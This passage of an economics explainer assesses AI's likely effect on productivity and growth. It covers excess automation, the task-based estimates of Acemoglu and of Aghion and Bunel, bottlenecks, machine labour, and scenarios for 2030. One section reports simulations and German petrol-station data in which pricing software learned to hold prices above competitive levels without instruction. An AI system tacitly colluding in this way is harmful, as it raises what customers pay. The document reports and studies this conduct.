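Google had little waste left in its data centres because it owned them, could measure the waste and kept whatever it saved. In the taxi market, no driver could profit from redesigning the whole market, and regulators faced no competition. AI is likely to find the largest allocation gains in places like the taxi market, but rules may stop anyone from using it there.

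### How AI could make allocation worse

#### Automating too much

Competition can also push firms to use AI too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker who loses the job replaces 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35.

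With ten equal firms, the firm that automates the task loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31.50. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so each firm keeps automating until the next task would cost $66.50 to convert. All ten would earn more if they stopped at $35. In general,

excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k

where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly tasks get harder to convert. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss. With very many firms, the rate in this example is twice the one that would maximise their joint profits.

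Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI increases excess automation, and that a tax on each automated task would correct it. But their result comes from a model, and they don't measure how much firms automate in practice. Their measure of efficiency counts profits and wages but leaves out what buyers gain when prices fall. A government or central bank could also offset part of the lost demand by keeping total spending up. The mechanism is plausible if displaced workers stay poor for a long time, but the factor of two is only an illustration.

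#### Too many messages

AI agents that make it easy to apply for jobs can overload employers. If 1,000 people each send 10 applications to a group of 100 employers, each employer receives 100 on average. If agents let everyone apply to all 100 employers, each receives 1,000 applications for the same number of jobs. A tailored letter also stops being a sign of real interest. Applying everywhere is still sensible for each applicant, since holding back would only reduce their own chances.

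Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for some actions. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets those sites charge AI agents for access. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to end price differences for the same goods, but it largely did not.

#### Software that keeps prices high

In a 2020 simulation, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs learned to charge above-competitive prices without being told to collude. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the high price, which made undercutting unprofitable.

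Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, found that stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins by 9 percent on average, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did. Assad and her colleagues inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the figures are approximate.

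If a station's price was 10 percent above cost, a 28 percent higher margin would raise it to 12.8 percent above cost. With an elasticity of demand of 1, Harberger's formula then gives lost output of 0.8 percent of sales, up from 0.5 percent. Customers would pay about 2.5 percent more per litre, and most of that would go to the station's owner. The lost output would be larger if firms throughout a supply chain used such software.

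## Adding up AI's savings task by task

Better allocation is only one way for AI to raise output. Most published estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy instead add up the time and money that firms save by using it on particular tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. The two best-known estimates use the same formula, but one is ten times the other.

### Hulten's theorem

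The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, when one activity becomes slightly more productive, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by

rise in TFP = (the activity's sales ÷ GDP) × rise in the activity's productivity

Suppose lorry firms sell $50 billion of services in an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion, and new routing software lets them make the same deliveries with 2 percent less labour, fuel and machinery. This frees $1 billion worth of inputs, which other firms can use to make $1 billion worth of other things. TFP rises by 0.1 percent, which is the lorry firms' sales as a share of GDP (5 percent) times their saving (2 percent). The calculation uses their sales, not just the value they add, because they also save fuel bought from other firms.

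Adding up savings this way works only if the economy is already efficient. The freed inputs are worth $1 billion elsewhere only if each input's price equals the value of its marginal product. In an efficient economy, economists can also ignore any movement of workers that follows the improvement, because moving a few workers hardly changes output when their marginal products are equal.

The argument that AI has little left to improve starts from the same premise, but the theorem allows a large gain if a technology improves much of what the economy does.

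### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the four inputs:

- Tasks that AI could speed up substantially make up 20 percent of GDP. Economists call these tasks "exposed" to AI.
- Using AI is profitable for 23 percent of the exposed tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
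- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27 percent. This is the average of a 14 percent gain in customer service and a 40 percent gain in professional writing.
- Labour earns 53.5 percent of the value added in exposed tasks.

Out of every $100 of GDP, $20 comes from exposed tasks, and firms use AI for $4.60 of that. Wages account for $2.46 of the $4.60, and AI saves 27 percent of those wages, or 66 cents. TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Acemoglu also gives a lower figure of about 0.5 percent, because the experiments mostly tested tasks with a clear measure of success, which AI learns more easily than other tasks.

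### Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent over ten years

They raised the exposed share to 60 percent, using a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. They raised the profitable share to 50 percent because computing is getting cheaper. According to the computer vision study, if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share of tasks worth automating rises from 23 to about 50 percent in a decade. Their estimate of a 40 percent saving includes a trial in which programmers finished a task in 56 percent less time. Acemoglu had left that trial out because he considered its task too narrow.

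Changing the share of exposed tasks in Acemoglu's calculation to 60 percent raises the gain from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Also using the higher profitable share raises it to 4.3 percent, adding the larger saving raises it to 6.4 percent, and adding the slightly higher labour share raises it to 6.8 percent.

The exposed share matters most, and there is little evidence for the 60 percent figure. It is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is about the same. Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23 percent, which implies that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years.

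Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that doesn't use the theorem. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points a year when Europe electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom of 1996–2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade. This method largely assumes its answer, since it compares AI only with technologies already known to have raised productivity growth.

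### When some industries gain more than others

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects separate gains for 65 American industries and combines them in a model where prices and spending adjust. In this model, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services such as law and the smallest in manual work such as construction. Two years earlier, the same economists had estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth*, a paper for the OECD.

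Uneven productivity gains can slow growth through the Baumol effect. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 making software and 50 nursing, and AI doubles the software makers' productivity. Weighting that gain by software's original share of spending gives a 41 percent rise in output. But people don't want twice as much software just because it is cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between software and nursing is 0.5, software's share of spending falls from 50 to 41 percent, nine software makers become nurses, and output rises by only 37 percent.

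If the nine stayed in software, where productivity is growing, output would rise by only 33 percent, because the extra software would be worth so little. Filippucci and colleagues prove in the supplemental appendix to their paper that, in a competitive economy, keeping workers in the growing sector generally raises output less than letting them move. The Baumol effect comes from people's limited demand for the cheaper product, and moving workers reduces it.

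The Baumol effect is also small unless the productivity gains are very large. If AI made the software makers 20 percent more productive instead of twice as productive, output would rise by 9.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent under the simple formula. Filippucci and colleagues likewise found that the effect could limit growth but made little difference to their projection.

Countries also differ in how much of their work AI can help with. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries. It projected gains up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries.

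### Where the theorem breaks down

#### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny improvements, because it holds each activity's share of spending fixed. In the software example, the error was 4 points when productivity doubled and 0.2 points when it rose by 20 percent. The error can be enormous if AI makes some tasks almost free while others stay slow. Models of such bottlenecks give very different answers from the task formula.

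#### Distorted economies

The formula is also wrong when inputs are in the wrong places. When workers are divided between the two farms to grow the most grain, Farm A grows 80 percent of it, and a 1 percent rise in Farm A's productivity raises the harvest by 0.80 percent, which matches the formula. With the tax that takes half of Farm A's harvest, each farm has 50 workers and Farm A grows two thirds of the grain. The formula then gives a gain of 0.67 percent, but the harvest rises by 0.83 percent, because the improvement draws half a worker from Farm B to Farm A, where the tax has left an extra worker adding twice as much grain. If Farm B's productivity rises by 1 percent instead, half a worker moves from Farm A to Farm B, and the harvest rises by 0.17 percent, half of what the formula gives.

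Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem to economies with markups and other distortions by adding a second term for changes in allocation. They found that reallocation made up half of American TFP growth after 1997. If the same were true of AI's gain, the total would be about twice what the task formula gives. But reallocation could also reduce the gain, for example if AI raises markups or helps most in firms that are already too big.

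#### New products and new ideas

The formula multiplies each improvement by the activity's current sales, so products that nobody sells yet get no weight. Aircraft would have had zero weight in 1900. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, objects that Acemoglu set aside the channels that could matter most, including AI's effect on research. Some evidence suggests that this omission already matters. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of American executives that firms' gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

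*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) reports Acemoglu's warning that some new AI tasks could have negative social value, in which case they might raise GDP without making people better off.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, from technologies whose effects last longer because they lead to further inventions. The task formula treats AI as the first kind. Aghion and Bunel note that their estimate leaves out the automation of research, which they expect to raise growth permanently by an amount they can't quantify.

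### The same sum with 2026 inputs

AI has improved a great deal since economists chose these inputs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, provide newer readings:

- Tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude at work amount to 14 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues call this conservative, because it counts assistance at half weight and uses data from late 2025.
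- AI handles about 10 percent of the occasions on which people do those tasks. This is a judgement from Census surveys of how many firms use AI, lowered because firms that use it do so for only some of their work.
- AI's productivity gain per task is 0.30 to 0.45, measured in logarithms. A gain of 0.45 means that a worker gets 57 percent more done in the same time.

With a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far. That is roughly half the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade, although AI does only 1.4 percent of all work.

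The 23 percent share of tasks for which AI is profitable is the input that AI's progress has most clearly made out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, which cuts the cost of computing for a given result by about two thirds a year. The fastest scenario in the computer vision study was a fall of 50 percent a year, which made 80 percent of exposed tasks profitable after ten years. Computing is only part of the cost of using AI, so 60 percent is a reasonable share to use in a new ten-year estimate.

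For the exposed share, half of all work is a reasonable figure. It is near the top of the range that experts judged feasible for much weaker models, and below the 62 percent of American workers who have office, professional, sales or management jobs. For the gain per task, 0.45 is the top of the range in current trials and firms. The result is

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.57 = 7.7 percent over ten years

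or close to 0.8 percentage points a year. Korinek and colleagues also calculated three scenarios for 2030, which they stress are not predictions:

| Estimate | Tasks AI can do | Share of these done with AI | Gain per task (log) | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten years | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 6.8% |
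| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 readings | 14% | 10% | 0.30–0.45 | 60% | 0.25–0.4% |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% |
| Updated inputs, ten years | 50% | 60% | 0.45 | 57% | 7.7% |

The extreme scenario uses an exact solution. The simple formula would give 14.4 percent, so the theorem's error is about one point even at that size.

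GDP rises by more than TFP, because better technology makes it worth building more machines and data centres. In the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario it is 32 percent higher.

The updated 7.7 percent depends most on how widely firms use AI. It assumes that AI does 30 percent of all work, about twenty times as much as now. If firms used AI for only a fifth of the tasks it can do, the gain would be 2.6 percent. The gain per task is also uncertain. Anthropic researchers estimated a gain of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which would mean that people finish tasks five times as fast. But the conversations don't show how long users then spent checking the answers. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments and found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials but 15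 to 30 percent in real workplaces. Most of those experiments used older models.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. More information about AI's abilities would therefore not settle how much AI could add to the economy.

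### What has shown up so far

Estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. Part of the difference is that the Census Bureau's figure gives tiny and large firms equal weight. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Yotzov's co-author Nicholas Bloom, adds that junior employees often fill in the Census survey and may not know what the rest of the firm does.

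Whichever figure is correct, most use is light. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues, whose data mostly run to June 2026, also find that adoption is growing fast, but that most firms use AI little or not at all and its effect on national productivity appears small.

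The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising output by 0.8 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. If their firms' capital stayed the same, growth accounting with a labour share of 60 percent would imply a TFP gain of 1.2 percent, or 0.4 points a year. That is about six times Acemoglu's rate and a little over half of Aghion and Bunel's. Executives in these surveys have predicted their firms' sales accurately, but the effect of a new technology is harder to predict, and they answered before the 2026 models came out.

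American labour productivity has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sees signs of AI in the figures as revised in early 2026.

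Luck disagrees, finding that none of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity grew faster. Growth in working hours slowed most after 2022 in industries that had kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic, so Luck thinks firms were mostly undoing earlier overstaffing. After adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and machines, TFP grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026. But Luck's industry data end in 2024, when AI was much weaker and fewer firms used it.

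The task formula also suggests that AI explains little of the acceleration. A gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent over about three years is roughly 0.1 points a year, while productivity growth rose by 1.1 points. The employees that Bloom and his co-authors surveyed reported using AI for 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. With a gain of 0.30 per task, this would have raised TFP by 0.8 percent, a larger effect but still less than 0.3 points a year, or about a quarter of the acceleration.

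### What lags and mismeasurement can explain

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that flat national figures could mean either that AI's effect is small even once everyone uses it or that firms are still adjusting. A lag like the one with electricity could explain the small gains in 2026, but it is equally compatible with an eventual gain of 0.7 or 7 percent.

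Reorganising can lower measured productivity for a while. Suppose a firm with 100 workers asks five of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm sells about 5 percent less, so statisticians record lower productivity, even though the five workers are creating something valuable. When the redesign later raises output, the statistics will show the gain without its full cost. This could hide a modest benefit from AI today, but only if firms are putting a lot of effort into reorganising. They don't seem to be, given that executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week.

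Workers may not use all the time they save to produce more. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume they do. If workers use half of the saved time to make their day easier, output rises by half as much as the formula predicts. They are still better off, but the shortfall in output is real and not the result of a lag or a measurement error.

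GDP also leaves out most of what American users gain from chatbots, which Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimate at $172 billion a year. That is about half a percent of GDP, similar to the formula's gain so far, so mismeasurement could hide an effect of that size. It could hardly hide a 5 percent gain in business output, which would be worth about $1.5 trillion a year in the United States, because people would receive that money as wages or profits, or save it through lower prices.

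## Bottlenecks, machine labour and the case for much faster growth

The task formula treats AI as a tool that helps a fixed number of workers do their existing work more cheaply. A machine that could do a whole job by itself would be more like an extra worker, and a country could build as many as it could afford. On the two farms, adding a second hundred workers raised the harvest by 41 percent, even though the first hundred were already in the best places. So an economy that already allocates everything well can still grow fast if it finds a new supply of labour.

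Some people close to the AI industry expect much faster growth soon. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote several of them, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" raises the possibility of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas themselves answer "Probably not".

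### An economy run by machines

If a country doubled its machines and buildings but not its workers, output would rise by only about a quarter, because capital earns roughly a third of income. Twice as many machines would also wear out each year. That is why saving more doesn't raise long-run growth in the model Lucas reviewed.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what changes if machines can do everything that workers do. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the machines can build more machines. The growth rate is

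growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose machines do all the work, and $300 of capital produces $100 of goods a year. If people save 25 percent, they put $25 into new machines, and $15 of that replaces the 5 percent of capital that wears out. The remaining $10 makes the capital stock, and so output, 3.3 percent larger. That is only a little faster than the American economy grows today. If capital is twice as productive, $300 of it yields $200 of goods, of which people save $50. After the same $15 of replacement, the economy grows by 11.7 percent a year.

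Full automation brings fast growth only if capital produces a lot without human help, which depends on how cheap the machines are. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms can spend money on either ordinary equipment or machines that replace workers. Suppose the average worker in a country produces $150,000 a year with $450,000 of equipment and buildings, and 40 percent of income goes to the owners of capital. A "machine worker" does everything that one person does at work.

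| Price of a machine worker | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $675,000 | $0.13 | None |
| $147,000 | $0.33 | 3% |
| $46,000 | $0.67 | 12% |
| $14,500 | $1.33 | 28% |

Firms start buying machine workers once the price falls below $675,000, because above that price ordinary equipment earns more. But at $675,000 an economy of machines would not save enough each year to replace those that wore out, so machines could not sustain growth alone. Each time the price falls by another two thirds or so, what capital produces doubles. The table assumes 5 percent depreciation and leaves out the machines' electricity use. If the machines wore out twice as fast, growth in the third row would be 7 percent.

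The formula applies only if these prices cover the work of nurses and electricians as well as accountants. If software does only office work, the economy will still be short of other workers.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online series, uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate the same quantity, the speed at which an economy's physical capital could reproduce itself once human labour was no longer needed.

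#### Land

The supply of land stays fixed however many machines are built. On the farms, half of the harvest went to land, so doubling the workforce fell well short of doubling the harvest. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income in modern economies, according to Trammell and Korinek. If machines can do all the work and land's share stays constant, long-run growth is the rate of technical change divided by land's share. This is the formula that Lucas used, with land in place of labour. With technical change of 1 percent a year, a land share of 5 percent gives growth of 20 percent a year, and a share of one half gives only 2 percent.

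The 20 percent depends on land's share staying small. If machines are a poor substitute for land and minerals, that share will rise as machines multiply, and growth will slow. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

### Machines that do research

As better technology kept lowering the price of machine workers, the economy would move down the table and growth would accelerate. AI could speed this up by doing the research behind that technology.

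Automating research alone might not be enough to make growth much faster, because ideas are getting harder to find. If each 1 percent improvement in technology makes research 3 percent less productive, a single doubling of research effort eventually makes technology 26 percent better, and then growth returns to its old rate. Doubling the effort every year would eventually make technology improve by 26 percent a year. AI that does the work of today's researchers would be a one-time increase in research effort, but a stock of AI researchers that keeps expanding could raise the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone could accelerate growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but might also leave growth rates bounded.

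Automating production and research together has a larger effect. Doubling the machines doubles output, and the extra output pays for twice as much research, which eventually makes technology 26 percent better. Output is then about 2.5 times its original level. Each further doubling of machines takes less time than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three reasons why AI could speed up growth about tenfold, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The other two are that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many jobs within a few years would cause a burst of output. They consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth, which does not mean that such growth is likely. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think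 tank, calls this kind of study useful as a thought experiment but limited as a method.

In some models, growth becomes very fast long before full automation. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. In that model, automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research. In a model by Epoch AI, a research group, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does 30 percent of tasks, and growth above 30 percent requires it to do 50 to 70 percent. In simulations of 2025 to 2045 by RAND, an American research organisation, growth is 3.8 percentage points a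 year faster with widespread AI agents than with AI used only as a tool. The simulated economy with agents is three times larger by 2045.

The 13 percent threshold depends on the model's assumption that tasks combine according to a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which people spend a fixed share of their money on each task however cheap it gets. Under that formula, output has no limit once even one task is free. World Commerce Review's column lists the formula among several important simplifications, and the case for slower growth starts by replacing it.

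### Making half of all tasks free

A bottleneck task limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become. An airline with free fuel and free aircraft still cannot fly more passengers than its pilots can carry. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones draw on the Baumol effect to apply this idea to AI. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

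Suppose an economy has two equally important sets of tasks, with 50 workers on each and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Output is then proportional to

1 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of work done in each set. It starts at 1/(1/50 + 1/50), or 25. AI then does as much of the first set as anybody could want, at no cost, so 1/a falls to zero. If the workers stay where they are, b is still 50 and output doubles to 50. If the 50 workers whose tasks are now free move to the second set, b rises to 100 and output quadruples.

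Half the work in the economy has become free, and output has risen by a finite amount. The limit depends heavily on how much remains for people to do:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Progress on tasks that AI already does well adds less and less. If AI made those tasks ten times as productive, and workers moved to the best places, output would rise 2.3-fold. It would rise 3.3-fold if the tasks became a hundred times as productive, and fourfold if they became free. Going from ten to a hundred times as productive on these tasks could therefore raise output by only 43 percent.

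The elasticity matters just as much. If f is the share of tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity, and workers move, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

If half of tasks became free, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its initial level with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.25, four times at 0.5, and 32 times at 0.8. At 1 there is no limit. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but report estimates that range from below one to above one. So economists don't have a reliable value for the elasticity, which this part of the debate depends on.

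Bottlenecks limit how much output can rise, but the same rise can happen slowly or quickly. A fourfold increase over forty years is growth of 3.5 percent a year, while over ten years it is 15 percent. Even with a strong bottleneck, output could grow at double-digit rates for a decade if automation is quick and workers can move.

### Seventy years of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines how bottleneck tasks, which it calls "weak links", have affected American automation since 1950. In its model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task. At a 3-point gap, a machine that starts level with a worker is about 80 percent more productive after twenty years.

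Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate. Improving existing machines soon adds little because the tasks they don't do limit output, so growth requires automating new tasks. One input to the calculation is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to determine which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic.

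They then simulated the future with automated research included. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, at which point the model is no longer realistic. Even then, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues on the same grounds that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

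#### Whether innovators would attack the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The example above shows how strong the incentive would be. Before AI, making the second set of tasks 10 percent more productive raises output by about 5 percent. Once the first set is free and everyone works on the second, the same improvement raises output by 10 percent in an economy four times as large, so it adds about eight times as much output.

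This is a good objection, but a large reward doesn't guarantee a solution. The Baumol effect has long been raising the reward for improving services where productivity lags, and many still improve slowly.

Coey also suggests giving the model a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment, as the stock of machines does, since AI in software engineering already looks more like a worker than a tool. That would weaken the bottleneck by adding to the input that now grows most slowly. He adds that a model fitted to forty years of data cannot reflect what the last few years have shown about AI, though he concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

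Digital workers would still leave physical work and work that people want a human to do. Robots could eventually do the physical work. Trammell and Korinek cite a conjecture that people will go on wanting humans for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. If people spend most of their money on such things, the need for human labour will keep measured growth down however capable machines become.

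### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply a model with bottlenecks to the next few years. Besides the task savings already described, the model includes machines that take over tasks, workers who have to change occupation, and investment that responds to higher returns.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
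| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2% | +14% | +56% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

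AI did about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires its share to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. The 15.4 percent growth would occur during that expansion and would probably slow once AI had taken over most office work, unless AI then spread to physical jobs or kept improving very quickly.

The scenarios also need a lot of investment. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56 percent larger would add machines and buildings worth nearly two years of GDP. Building them in three and a half years would take more than half of GDP a year, on top of normal investment. The substantial scenario would take about 14 percent of GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge assuming that capital is easier to add than normal saving would allow, because investors around the world can finance AI hardware and companies can build it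 in a year or two. If capital responds a third as strongly, the GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent in the extreme scenario and from 8.3 to 6.4 percent in the substantial one.

Carollo and colleagues report that some things data centres need, such as memory chips, have already risen in price, which is a sign of strain.

Other assumptions make the scenarios too cautious. The model leaves out robots, and automated research has little effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because research still needs physical work and new knowledge builds up slowly. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a lower bound, since better research doesn't lead to better AI in the model.

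They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the answers implied growth of 3 to 10 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

#### What AI companies are betting on

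Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer a growth forecast from AI companies' spending by estimating how much growth would justify it. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, which summarises the paper, the five companies with the largest data-centre businesses invested about $380 billion in 2025. The paper estimates this will rise to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 19 percent of American private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. In the model, plans on this scale imply that average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent.

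The 7 percent figure depends on the companies' judgement, and firms in a race can overbuild because each fears falling behind. Still, the spending is a problem for the efficient-markets argument that AI has little left to add. That argument assumes profit-seekers are good at judging where money remains to be made, and they are investing more than a trillion dollars a year in the expectation that AI has much more to add. But that sum is only about 3 percent of American GDP, far less than the substantial scenario would need.

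### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard theory allows for explosive economic growth. But they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast.

One recommendation is to ask how rich people will be in fifteen years before guessing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the usual American rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times in thirty. The calculation is a useful check on careless claims about growth, though it doesn't show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

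In their view, double-digit growth needs all five of these conditions:

- **AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.** Electricity spread slowly, and most firms still make only light use of AI. AI agents may spread faster, since they need less help from the people around them.
- **People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.** This is the bottleneck problem. It fails if money moves to messy jobs, scarce materials or services in which the human contact is the point.
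- **Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.** If displaced workers cut their spending, firms may have less reason to expand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked through models of this and found that growth would turn negative only under unrealistic conditions, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of forecasts. Governments have tools to counteract it.
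- **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.** Jones points out that weak links could bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.
- **Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.** The falling productivity of research works against this, and a larger AI research effort would have to outrun it.

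The conditions may not all be necessary. An economy of machine workers that cost $46,000 each would grow by 12 percent a year with no further improvement in technology, although making them that cheap would take a lot of progress. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent even though people shift their spending towards work that AI doesn't do and automated research adds almost nothing. The second and fifth conditions therefore seem to matter more for keeping growth above 10 percent for decades than for getting it there briefly.

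The five hurdles are also linked, because an AI good enough to automate research would probably be good at automating other work too. If each had an even chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing all five would be about 3 percent if they were independent, but it is higher when they are linked in this way.

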